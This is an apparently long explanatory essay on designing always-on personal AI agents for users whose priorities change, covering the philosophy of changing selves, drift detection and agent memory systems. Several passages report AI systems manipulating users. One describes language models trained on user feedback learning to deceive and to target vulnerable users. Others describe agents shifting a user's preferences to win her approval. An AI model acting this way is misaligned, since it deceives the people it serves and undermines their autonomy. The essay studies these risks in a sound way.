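Training a recommender on clicks is close to optimizing real-time reward. Training a language model on human ratings can resemble optimizing final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, by which time the answer may have flattered or misled them.

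Under ParetoUD, the agent may follow a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no agent ("unambiguous desirability"). Among the policies that pass, it must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The agent can still help people under these rules. For example, if Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, the agent may encourage either career.

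For Dana, suppose that only the June and December versions are possible, and that they rate a week of the agent's work like this:

| Agent's work | Dana in June | Dana in December |
|---|---|---|
| All on A | −2 | 8 |
| All on B | 6 | −1 |
| No agent | 0 | 0 |

If the agent spends a fixed share x of its time on A and each rating is averaged in proportion to time spent, June Dana's rating is 6 − 8x and December Dana's is 9x − 1. Both are at least zero when x is between about 11% and 75%. Every share in that range also passes the second test, because any shift towards A makes June Dana worse off and any shift towards B makes December Dana worse off. So ParetoUD would usefully stop the agent from working on A alone, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent should spend a fifth of its time on A or two thirds.

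### Has training produced this kind of influence?

An agent may have an incentive to influence its user and never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) separates three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the agent's performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would tend to learn the behaviour, and otherwise *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Training an agent only for immediate performance can hide an incentive that is present, though other details of the training may reveal it again.

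An agent's good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that its objective is safe. The agent may have had too little training to find unsafe behaviour that its objective rewards, or may have missed it by chance. Krueger and colleagues address this with "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will pursue any incentive that its training reveals. A designer could test the training method for Dana's agent this way before anyone used the agent, although passing a simple test wouldn't guarantee good behaviour over months of real work.

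Language models rewarded for user feedback can learn to influence the users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others appropriately. A company could easily miss this, because a test on 30 randomly chosen users would have about a 55% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

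Williams and Carroll simulated the users and made some of them manipulable, so the experiment shows that this training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. The models also learned to get good ratings, which is different from changing someone's wants over several months. Dana's agent might never train on her reactions, but if its underlying model had trained on other people's, it could have learned to recognise users who are easy to sway.

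Designers can also try to estimate a system's influence on users' preferences before they deploy it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) learn from past data how users' preferences develop, and predict the shifts a new recommender would cause. They define some shifts as safe and penalise the recommender for departing from them. In simulation, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to safe shifts than those trained without it.

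The method needs a model of how preferences produce choices, but nobody can observe preferences directly to check it. The researchers reply that a model that predicts behaviour well deserves some confidence, which is reasonable for a platform with many users. Predictions about Dana, however, would have to rely mostly on data from other people, and someone would still have to decide whether a move back to A counted as safe.

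### Does a past want still count?

Derek the poet comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the story is different. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He then lost it without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. Parfit asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. A theory that gives equal weight to all of a person's desires, whenever they have them, seems to imply that it does, even though he no longer wants to write any.

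For Parfit, whether a past desire still counts depends on what kind of desire it was and how it ended. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if I still feel like it then, and nothing is lost if the desire has gone. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines working and paying for fifty years to save Venice, and then no longer caring because of a new passion. If he stopped caring because he changed his mind about what was worth wanting, he can plausibly ignore the old desire, since it rested on a judgement he now rejects. This doesn't hold if he regards the change of mind as a corruption.

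Dana's agent would therefore need to know why she lost interest in B. If she only ever wanted B for as long as it excited her, that want has lapsed. If she decided that B was a bad idea, the agent can follow her new judgement, unless the change was a corruption. Six months of polished drafts for A and none for B are a reason to check for that, because A may now look better only because nobody has helped with B. If she drifted away, as Parfit did from poetry, it would be strange for the agent to insist on B.

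Parfit thinks that when people act on values or ideals, they must give priority to the ones they now accept. He considers the objection that it is arrogant for people to assume their present values are better than their past or future ones. He replies that if this doubt justified giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future values, it would also justify giving equal weight to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right.

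This priority belongs to the person who is choosing. In December, it supports Dana's decision to work on A. In June, when the agent kept drafting for A, her values favoured B. Parfit's view thus supports Dana's keeping A in December without justifying how the agent led her to it.

### Judging a life while living it

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses choices that affect what the chooser will prefer. In one example, a philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life they choose. In another, someone deciding whether to marry will prefer whichever life they don't choose.

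Bykvist points out that two natural principles conflict in such cases. One is that a life is good for you if you would favour it while living it. The other is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you lived. Here is an example, in which positive numbers mean that the person favours a life and zero means indifference:

| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
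|---|---|---|
| While living life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While living life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The person prefers life 1 in both rows, so life 1 is better for them by the second principle. But they would be indifferent to life 1 if they lived it and would favour life 2 if they lived that, so only life 2 is good for them by the first principle. The two principles therefore conflict, because a life that is good for someone can't be worse for them than one that isn't.

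Bykvist keeps the first principle and recommends that we "think diagonally", which means comparing a person's attitude to life 1 while living it with their attitude to life 2 while living it. Here that gives 0 for life 1 and 6 for life 2. On this view, a person's attitude to a life they aren't living doesn't affect how good that life would be for them.

For Dana, this means comparing what she would think of A after months on A with what she would think of B after months on B. Her current rating of −1 for B doesn't count, because she isn't living that life. If June Dana's 6 is a fair guide to how she would feel about B, A rates higher, 8 to 6. But June Dana had spent little time on B, and none of it with the agent's help, so 6 could easily be too low.

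Taken alone, the diagonal rule would also favour converting Bob, because he rates life as a conspiracy theorist at 100 and his natural life at 10. Carroll and colleagues object that this kind of approach relies on future selves who may have been unduly influenced. Bykvist's partial defence is to count only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic, which would probably exclude those of the influenced Bob. We would still have to decide whether Dana's liking for A is autonomous, given that it grew out of six months of convenient drafts. Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, but Dana's changed partway through hers.

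### Averaging past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves*, about the book of the same name, describes a long struggle over whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew's current values might favour staying child-free, while the values Pettigrew would have as a parent might favour adopting. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values who have to decide together. In the book, Pettigrew combines the person's current beliefs about what will happen with a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. A University of Bristol project summary compares this to averaging climate scientists' estimates of sea level, and identifies choosing the weights as the main difficulty.

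The weights would certainly matter for Dana. Leave out her future selves for now, and give June Dana a weight of w and December Dana 1 − w. Using the earlier ratings, the two options are worth

all on A: −2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 10w

all on B: 6w − (1 − w) = 7w − 1

A wins if w, the weight given to June Dana, is below 9/17, or about 0.53. With equal weights, A wins by 3 to 2.5, but a weight of 0.55 for June Dana reverses the result. The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to June Dana and December Dana. If December Dana has become a more generous rater, she gets undue influence.

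One objection to Pettigrew's method is that its answer can depend on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. Pettigrew replies that the description of each outcome should include everything that any of the selves cares about. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward but worry that people who reassess the weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans.

An always-on agent makes this harder because it can affect which selves exist. If every future month counted as a self, the agent could draw Dana further into A, producing a long series of future Danas who loved it and outvoted June Dana. A designer could prevent this by fixing the weights in advance or by giving no weight to selves the agent helped create, but the second option requires knowing which selves those are.

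The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can choose rationally whether to have a *personally transformative experience*, one that changes their values, because the values they have beforehand differ from those they will have afterwards. Pettigrew's averaging tries to answer this argument, but according to Carroll and colleagues, Paul did not find it convincing. If Paul is right and the change in Dana was deep enough to count as transformative, then Dana in June had no rational way to decide whether to become someone who prefers A, and her agent was in no better position to decide for her.

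Paul has also applied the idea to outside influence. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people if the nudge leaves them better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein noticed that a nudge can pass this test simply because it changed the values people use to judge it (Pettigrew, 2022, *Nudging for changing selves*). Dana's approval of A in December has this weakness. According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew proposed a stricter test, in which the person must approve of the nudge both before and after it.

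Drafting only for A would probably fail the stricter test, because June Dana rated it −2. The main objection to the test is that it also blocks changes people resist at first but are later glad of, like Diana's exercise. Pettigrew can reply that the test uses people's overall judgements, which already give some weight to their other selves, so Diana might dislike a nudge but still approve of it overall. June Dana might also approve of the drafts if she gave enough weight to her future self's enjoyment, but the agent never asked her.

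These theories are mostly about how to choose well, but Dana may care as much about who makes the choice. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that values can change from outside forces or from within, and that philosophers have hardly considered what this means for autonomy. Two people could come to like A equally, one because she thought it over and the other because her agent never offered her anything else. Averaging their utilities would treat both cases the same.

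### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should be aligned with the standards appropriate to its role, rather than with its user's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that much existing training already works this way. The people who compare a model's answers usually apply standards such as harmlessness instead of reporting what they would want as users, and the model learns those standards from their judgements.

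This approach makes Dana's case easier, because the agent doesn't have to work out which version of Dana is right. A good human assistant who heard in December that Dana preferred A would work on A, because that is Dana's decision. The assistant would also tell her that they had prepared nothing for B since June, and offer to prepare something. In June, a good assistant would have asked her about the drafts for A before producing another hundred.

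One objection is that somebody has to write the standards. A company that profits when people use its agent more could decide that a good assistant always has something ready. Standards can also be paternalistic, and people disagree about whether an assistant should raise a project that its employer has dropped. A defender could reply that each of the eight objectives also depends on a judgement about which influence is acceptable, usually one that users never see. But a company can publish a standard such as "offer comparable help with the alternatives", and Dana can complain if her agent breaks it.

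Role standards also let a designer have the agent follow Dana's stated preference when deciding what to do tonight, without counting her approval as a success when scoring or training the agent. If December Dana's approval raised the agent's score, the agent would have the same incentive to change her mind as the system that converted Bob.

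## How should old evidence lose its weight?

Dana's agent needed 60 days to notice her move from A to B because it gave a day in April the same weight as yesterday. It would notice sooner if old days counted for less. But an agent that discounts old days too quickly will mistake a busy week for a change in priorities and lose track of commitments that rarely appear in the log.

### Fading and windows

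*Exponential discounting* shrinks all past evidence by the same factor every day. Suppose the agent keeps a score S, adds 1 for each day Dana works on A, subtracts 1 for each day on B, and takes the odds in favour of A to be 4 to the power S. With discounting, the rule becomes

new S = γ × old S + 1 for a day on A, or − 1 for a day on B

A half-life of h days means γ = 2^(−1/h), so a day's work counts half as much after h days. With a half-life of 14 days, γ is about 0.95, and S settles around 12 during a long spell on A instead of climbing forever. After the switch, S takes about 14 days on average to fall to zero. When the record is long, this average delay equals the half-life, however strong the daily evidence is.

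A three-day half-life would cut the delay to three days. But while A was still Dana's priority, ordinary off-days would make the agent favour B on about 3% of days.

A *sliding window* keeps the last w days at full weight and ignores everything earlier. When Dana switches projects, the agent's estimate of Dana's priorities changes once most of the window falls after the switch, so a 30-day window gives an average delay of 15 days. The designer has to choose the length in advance, and a short window discards useful evidence while Dana stays with one project.

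ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, adjusts the window to the data. Each day it tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the share of days on A in the two. If the shares differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. The threshold is

√[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2]

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of days in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the chance of a false alarm that the designer will accept at each check. Dana's share falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a difference of 0.6. With δ at 5% and 60 days on A behind her, that difference typically passes the threshold after 16 days on B. ADWIN is no faster here than the 30-day window, but its window keeps growing while nothing changes.

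### One chance in ninety

These methods forget by a rule. The agent could instead drop the assumption that caused the delay, which was that Dana's priority never changes. Suppose it assumes that every night there is a 1 in 90 chance that she switches to the other project. Before it looks at the day's work, it calculates

P(A today) = P(A yesterday) × 89/90 + P(B yesterday) × 1/90

and then applies Bayes' rule as before. Even if the agent was certain of A yesterday, its belief today is only 89/90, so the odds on A before a new observation can't exceed 89 to 1. The fixed learner's odds reached 4³⁶.

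Starting from that ceiling, four days on B in a row have this effect:

| Day on B | Odds on A before the day's work | Odds on A after it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89 | 22 |
| Second | 18 | 4.5 |
| Third | 4.3 | 1.06 |
| Fourth | 1.06 | 0.27 |

After the fourth day, the agent favours B by nearly 4 to 1. In practice the odds on A start a little lower, because even an unbroken run of A days raises them only to about 67 to 1. Dana also still works on A one day in five after her switch. Allowing for both effects, the agent first favours B after an average of four or five days, compared with 60 days for the fixed learner.

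Nobody knows whether 90 days is the right figure for Dana, but a poor guess has little effect on how quickly the agent adjusts. If the agent assumed one change a year, its odds would be capped at 364 to 1, and it would need five days of contrary evidence, instead of four, to reverse its belief.

### Off-days and yearly duties

An agent that can reverse its belief after four days of evidence will sometimes do so by chance. Even if Dana never leaves A, her ordinary off-days will make the agent favour B about once every four months, usually for a day or two. If the agent waited until the odds for B reached 10 to 1 before stopping work on A, these false alarms would come only every five or six years, but the average delay after a real switch would rise to about eight days.

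Those figures apply only if off-days are independent. A ten-day deadline on B would convince the agent at either threshold that her priorities had changed, unless it found the deadline in her calendar and gave those days little weight. A slower filter would be less affected by the deadline but would also take longer to detect a real change.

Forgetting causes the most trouble with commitments that last for years but seldom produce work. Suppose Dana audits a charity's accounts every March. If the agent hears nothing more about it, the 1/90 filter moves its belief halfway back towards even odds every 31 days, so by the following February the belief is almost back to even odds. With a 14-day half-life, last March's work keeps about one sixteen-millionth of its weight by then. But audit work isn't expected in September, so its absence then is no evidence that she has stopped. The agent should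 treat silence as evidence only when it would have expected to see work if the commitment still held.

### Dating the change

The filter estimates which project Dana prefers now, but not when she changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate the *run length*, the time since the last change. Dana's agent would keep one hypothesis for each possible run length, along with its probability and a count of her A and B days since that run began. Each new day, it would

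1. work out how well each hypothesis predicted the day's work from its own count;
2. multiply each hypothesis's probability by that figure and by 89/90, and make its run one day longer;
3. gather the remaining 1/90 from every hypothesis into a new run of length zero;
4. rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and update the counts.

Suppose Dana has spent 48 of 60 days on A, then works on B for four days in a row. An agent that starts each run with no expectation about what share of days will go to A would put the chance of a recent change slightly above 50%, rising to about 80% after a fifth day on B. It detects the change about as quickly as the filter, without needing to be given the 0.8. It also estimates the date of the change, which it can record in its notes. The two methods are closely related. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes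 the run-length calculation as essentially the standard one for hidden Markov models, and the 1/90 filter is a very simple hidden Markov model.

The list of hypotheses grows by one every day (*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, 2013). Adams and MacKay keep the list short by dropping the least likely run lengths when their combined probability is below a threshold, such as one in ten thousand.

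Adams and MacKay's method assumes that what happened before a change doesn't help the agent predict what comes after. If Dana goes back to A in the autumn, the agent must learn her habits on A again, whereas the filter already has them stored. The method also assumes that changes are sudden, but a slow loss of interest over three months has no single date to find. Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from drilling a well, on stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and on the dates of coal-mining disasters, and all three models treat the data as a series of abrupt shifts.

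### How much forgetting is right?

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out the best that any learner can guarantee. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees the reward only for the one it picked. Its *regret* is how much less it earns than someone who always knew the best option at that moment. Besbes and colleagues let the average rewards change in any way, suddenly or gradually, as long as the total movement over T rounds stays within a budget V. They prove that the worst-case regret must then be at least of order

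(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

and that a suitable strategy comes close to it. If nothing changes, the order is only √T.

A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose the learner uses its last w observations and the rewards move by v = V/T per round. Chance error in its estimate is about 1/√w, and the error from outdated observations is about w × v. Increasing w reduces the first error but increases the second. They balance when w is about v^(−2/3), which leaves an error of about v^(1/3) per round, or V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) over T rounds. So if Dana's priorities changed eight times as fast, her agent should use a quarter as many observations, and even then its errors would double.

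If the budget grows in proportion to time, regret does too, so an agent whose user keeps changing at a steady rate can't expect its average error to shrink to zero, even after years. The best it can do is forget at about the right speed, which requires knowing how fast she changes. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) describes a way to do without that knowledge, using a second learner that tries different window lengths and favours those that bring higher rewards. In a simulation where the amount of change was unknown, this did much better than a single sliding window. But the method needs many rounds of clear rewards, and Dana's agent gets only one day of ambiguous evidence at a time.

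### From odds to notes

Most language-model agents record a user's priorities as sentences, not as odds that can be discounted over time. A sentence such as "Dana's focus is A" is either in the prompt or not. Designers of agent memory have therefore tried to give each note an explicit status that new evidence can change.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, the prototype that scored 68% on *STALE*, to settle conflicts as soon as new evidence arrives. When a chat session ends, a language model extracts what the session implies about the user's present state. CUPMem then looks for older entries that this might affect, first in the same category, then in categories that common sense connects to it (an injury can affect a commute, for example), and finally in the rest of the store. The model keeps each entry it finds, archives it as stale, replaces it, or marks the matter as unknown. Marking it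 as unknown stops the agent from falling back on A when Dana has clearly left A but hasn't said what comes next.

With the same GPT-4o-mini model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7%. It answered 90% of direct questions correctly and 76.5% of those with a false premise, on which most systems scored close to zero. On ordinary requests it scored only 37.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63% without it. Ordinary requests are closest to an always-on agent's work, so the overall score overstates how well the design suits such an agent. Chao and colleagues didn't test the components separately, and since every scenario contains a change, the score doesn't measure how often CUPMem would retire a belief that was still true. CUPMem also depends on a fixed list of categories. One is the user's current focus, which may hold several entries at once, so a new entry for B wouldn't automatically displace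 A.

TEPA, from Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, uses counts. It files each memory under a key, such as "Dana's main project", with a value, such as A. Later evidence under the same key either confirms or contradicts the value, and TEPA estimates the chance that it still holds as

(confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + contradictions + 2)

TEPA revokes the memory if this value falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 with at least three recent outcomes. It moves a revoked memory to an archive that the agent doesn't normally search, and can restore the memory if new evidence supports it.

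Zhou and colleagues tested this on tasks where the right tool changed without warning. After a complete reversal, an agent that kept every memory active succeeded 21% of the time, worse than the 31% of an agent with no memory. An agent that cleared its whole memory after detecting failure succeeded 80% of the time. TEPA succeeded 95% of the time, but only 21% with revocation removed, so revocation accounts for its gain over the agent that kept every memory active.

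Those tasks gave much cleaner evidence than Dana's log does, because the old tool failed consistently after the reversal. At the start of June, her priority for A would have 48 confirmations and 12 contradictions, and with her usual mix of days the overall count would take about 300 more days to fall below 0.3. The rule about recent outcomes would act much sooner, perhaps too soon. If it looked at only three outcomes, two off-days would be enough to revoke A, which happens about every 19 days even when she hasn't changed.

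The results on preferences were weaker. A version of TEPA that also tests new memories before using them succeeded 91% of the time on a stream of changing preferences, no better than an agent with no memory. This was probably because fresh feedback in each session already gave the answer. TEPA also depends on evidence being filed under the right key. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, success after the reversal fell from 95% to 78%. Dana's remark about booking a hall for B's launch would help only if the agent filed it under her main project, not venues.

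### Marking a preference without erasing it

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, argue that overwriting a memory loses the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has withdrawn. Their system writes each belief as a record with four fields:

| Field | What it holds | Possible record for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The belief itself | A is Dana's main project |
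| Evidence | The observations behind it | Her messages of 3 and 17 March |
| Scope | Where it applies | Work, not family |
| Status | Active, superseded or retracted | Superseded by B in June |

The agent may still need a superseded record, for instance if Dana asks what she was doing in the spring, but a retracted record is one she has asked it to stop using, whether or not it is true.

Like the 1/90 filter, the system from Lu and colleagues is based on the idea of a belief about a hidden state that can change between observations, but it doesn't calculate probabilities. A small language model trained for the task reads the raw history and the current request, then writes the relevant records from scratch each time. An error in one set of records therefore doesn't carry over into the next, whereas it can when an agent keeps rewriting a summary.

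On PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalised answers, HabitusMem answered 53.7% of questions correctly with one agent and 48.4% with another. The best rival memory systems scored 48.9% and 43.8%, and agents that read the full history scored 56.9% and 52.7%. HabitusMem also had the highest average scores of the memory systems on *VitaBench 2.0*, though one rival came within two points.

The status labels were not the main reason for these gains. When Lu and colleagues rewrote the training material as plain bullet points, without evidence, scope or status, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. On *VitaBench 2.0*, one agent succeeded in all four attempts on 17% of tasks with the plain notes, compared with 13% with the original format. Leaving out the training on how to update old records slightly helped one agent and slightly hurt the other. Hiding the current request from the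 writer, by contrast, lowered accuracy by about 14 points. This dependence on the request is a weakness for an always-on agent, which often has only its own plan to use as the request.

A separate set of small tests measured the effect of the labels. When a preference had been superseded, both agents chose correctly in 9 of 10 cases with labels. One agent was also tested with plain notes and chose correctly in 8. When the user had withdrawn a preference, the writer marked it as retracted in all 10 cases, but both agents mostly used it anyway, even though they could read the instruction. One respected the retraction once and the other twice.

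TEPA avoids that failure by keeping revoked memories out of the prompt. But an agent can't recognise an outdated assumption without seeing a record of it. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a user withdrew a preference for modernist architecture, and the record helped the agent reject three answers that brought the preference up again in other words. For Dana, a sensible compromise would be to show the agent one line recording her move from A to B in June, and to leave the spring's detailed notes on A in the archive until somebody asks for them.

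HabitusMem also loses information for a reason unrelated to its labels. Its writer can read only a limited amount, so on *VitaBench 2.0* it reads just the start and the most recent part of the history. After months of work, it could miss a change in the middle entirely.

### What happens in a dream

Dreaming, Anthropic's clean-up process for agent memory, runs between sessions. Anthropic announced it on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026), and it is still a research preview. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Dreams*, a dream reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It then writes a second store with duplicates merged, stale or contradicted entries replaced with the latest value, and any new patterns added. This takes from minutes to a few hours.

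The original store stays unchanged, so a person can compare it with the new one and discard the new one. Developers can also let dreams update the memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Review is a safeguard against a dream that deletes something important, but the reviewer is normally the developer who runs the agent. The developer can spot a garbled note, but only Dana would know that "focus: A" is out of date.

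There is little evidence so far about how well dreams remove stale entries. In a live demonstration, a dream found one entry that the transcripts showed was no longer valid. The announcement reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by the legal software company Harvey, but it attributes the increase to agents remembering things like workarounds for particular file types. Neither Anthropic page reports what share of stale entries a dream removes, or how many valid ones it removes by mistake.

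The choice of sessions matters as much as the dream itself, because it acts as a sliding window. A hundred sessions cover more than three months for an agent that runs once a night, but only about four days for one that wakes every hour. If most of those sessions are the agent's own nights on A, work on A is the pattern most likely to stand out in the transcripts.

### Forgetting when the agent wrote the evidence

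All these methods trust recent evidence more than old evidence. That is a mistake if the agent produced the recent evidence itself. Suppose again that Dana has moved to B, that the agent counts its own nightly work on A as hers, and that it now uses the 1/90 filter. The delay depends on its share of the log:

| Agent's share of the log | Average days until it first favours B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 |
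| 40% | 13 |
| 60% | 37 |
| 80% | 260 |
| 90% | 2,000 |

When the agent makes 40% of the entries, the fixed learner would on average never have recovered. The filter does recover, because its odds against B stay low enough for a short run of B entries to reverse them by chance. Once the agent favours B, it moves its own work there, and mistaking its own entries for Dana's then happens to support the correct conclusion. When the agent makes 90% of the entries, the filter would wait more than five years for such a run. If the agent labelled its own entries, the delay would return to four or five of Dana's working days, whatever the agent's share.

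Neither labels nor forgetting would help if the drafts had drawn Dana herself back to A. Forgetting could even make the cause harder to find, because the oldest evidence fades first, including whatever she did before the agent started preparing work for her. The agent should exempt those early weeks from decay and store them with their dates. It can't use them to determine what she wants now, but they are the only part of its log that it didn't influence.

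## When should the agent ask, and how should it put the question?

Dana could tell her agent in one sentence what its filter needs four or five days of her work to infer. But she set the agent up to save time, and answering questions takes time. So the agent needs a rule for when a question is worth asking, and a way to word it that doesn't suggest the answer.

### Five minutes against sixty

The usual rule for when to ask goes back to Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. According to AI Engineer's history of personal agents, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted its help, then acted if the probability was high, did nothing if it was low, and asked if it was in between. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) credits the same paper with the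 idea that an assistant should weigh the value of acting against the disruption to the user.

Decision theorists call the worth of an answer its *value of information*, meaning the expected loss without the answer minus the expected loss with it. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong about Dana's priority, L the cost of preparing for the wrong project, and C the cost of a question. If her answer is always right, the agent should ask when

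p × L > C

Suppose a wrong day's preparation wastes 60 minutes of Dana's time and a question takes 5. The agent should then ask when its chance of error is above 5/60, or 8.3%. After a long run of days on A, an agent with the 1/90 filter would exceed that threshold after two consecutive days on B, well before it would have concluded on its own that her priority had changed. Dana's ordinary off-days would also trigger a needless question at least once a month, but each would take only 5 minutes.

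An answer is often useful for more than one day, which lowers the threshold for asking. If the agent would otherwise stay wrong for ten days, L is 600 minutes and the threshold drops to 0.8%. Unreliable answers raise the threshold. If Dana names the wrong project one time in ten because she is in a hurry, the agent still wastes an average of 6 minutes a day after asking, so for a single day's work it should ask only if its chance of error is at least 18.3%.

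### What an interruption costs

The 5 minutes is a guess, and researchers can't yet offer a much better figure. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026), a survey of research on always-on assistants, describes two groups of researchers who have hardly cited each other. From 1999 to 2017, the first group rigorously modelled the downsides of interrupting people, but had no assistant capable enough to use the models. Since 2024, the second group has had capable assistants, but has measured these downsides only separately, such as false alarms, mental effort, breaches of manners or computing time.

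Evaluation is the main obstacle, according to An. Mobile health programs can learn when to send prompts by randomising the timing and measuring a validated outcome. General assistants have no such outcome, so designers have no agreed measure to reward when training them to time their questions well. This uncertainty matters for Dana because her threshold is 1.7% if a question takes 1 minute of her time, but 25% if it breaks her concentration and she loses 15 minutes.

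A question disrupts the user less if the agent times it well. Microsoft's design guidelines for AI products recommend timing interruptions by the user's current task and environment. This is hard because the signals are ambiguous. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* that a writer who pauses may be concentrating, stuck or rereading. An always-on agent has an easier option because it does most of its work overnight and can hold a question about priorities until Dana next opens its messages. Designers may be tempted to have the agent contact the user first instead. On 28 October, dots began sending some users text messages on their own initiative, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

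How the agent opens the exchange may matter too. *Jarvis* (2026) tested a speech agent that joins group conversations. At first the agent spoke without asking, and in the next part of the test it raised a hand and waited for permission. Its average rating for being "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, while ratings of its timing hardly changed. The hand-raising part always came second, so participants may have got used to the agent, although they also preferred hand-raising when asked to choose. For Dana, the equivalent would be a small mark that appears when the agent has a question, so that she can open the question when she likes.

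### Why a confident agent never asks

The rule uses the agent's own estimate of p, which is least accurate when Dana most needs the agent to ask. Suppose an entrenched agent estimates a 1% chance that it is wrong. It expects guessing to waste an average of 0.6 minutes a day, so it doesn't ask, because asking takes 5 minutes. If it is actually wrong on 30% of such days, guessing wastes an average of 18 minutes a day, 13 more than asking would have taken.

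This agent would ask if it looked further ahead, since avoiding a 1% chance of ten days of wasted preparation is worth 6 minutes. Looking ahead wouldn't be enough to make the fixed learner ask, because a month after Dana had left, it put the odds on A at 69 billion to one. Even if it counted ten years of wasted preparation, it would value her answer at less than a thousandth of a second.

The agent should therefore ask some questions on a schedule that doesn't depend on its confidence. Suppose Dana has a 1 in 90 chance of switching each day, the agent never notices a switch by itself, and it asks every n days. A switch then goes unnoticed for about n/2 days, so the average daily cost in minutes is roughly

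5/n + 60 × (n/2)/90 = 5/n + n/3

This is lowest when n is √15, or about four days. Stigler and Becker described the same trade-off for shoppers, who search again only when prices have had time to change. Questions and wasted work take about 2.6 minutes of Dana's day if the agent asks every four days, about 3 if it asks weekly, and about 10 if it asks monthly.

An agent whose filter works well would catch most switches in the user's priorities within a week, so it would gain little from asking about them every month. But the agent can't easily tell whether its filter works well. When 80% of the log was the agent's own unlabelled work, the filter took an average of 260 days to detect a switch. A monthly question would cut that to about 15 days and would take an average of 10 seconds a day of the user's time.

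Scheduled questions also test whether the agent's confidence is justified. If it really were wrong only 1% of the time, the chance of finding three or more errors in a year of monthly questions would be about 1 in 5,000. If the true rate were 30%, three or four errors would be typical.

### "Still focused on A?"

All of this assumes that Dana's answer reflects what she wants, but the wording of the question can distort it. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements put to them. In a Pew Research Center experiment, 55% of Americans agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. When Pew asked others to choose between that statement and one that favoured diplomacy, 33% chose military strength.

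"Still focused on A?" invites the same kind of agreement. It is also the question an agent is most likely to ask, because it comes straight from the agent's notes. Suppose Dana always says yes if A is her priority, and says yes half the time if it isn't, because she is busy and the question sounds like a formality. The question is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles to 16.7%. If the true chance of error was 30% before she answered, a yes lowers it only to 18%. An agent that recorded her yes as proof would be harder to correct than if it had never asked.

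The figure of one half is a cautious assumption, given that simulated users in Kaneko and colleagues' experiment corrected only 31% of the wrong values an assistant carried forward. The assistant mentioned those values only in passing, and a direct question would probably prompt more corrections.

Asking Dana to choose between A and B removes the bias towards answering yes, but it still limits her to projects the agent knows about. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked American voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy and only 8% gave an answer that wasn't on the list. When interviewers didn't read out a list, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that wasn't one of the five. If Dana's main concern since June has been her mother's health, she may never mention it when asked to choose between A and B.

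Open questions take more effort to answer, and the agent may misread the reply. A reasonable approach is to ask "What do you most want to get done this week?" first and offer a choice only if the answer is unclear. The choice should include "neither", and the agent should vary the order of the options and preselect none, since people tend to accept defaults. The agent should also ask before it starts the night's work, because if Dana first sees a finished draft for A, her answer will partly reflect the work already done.

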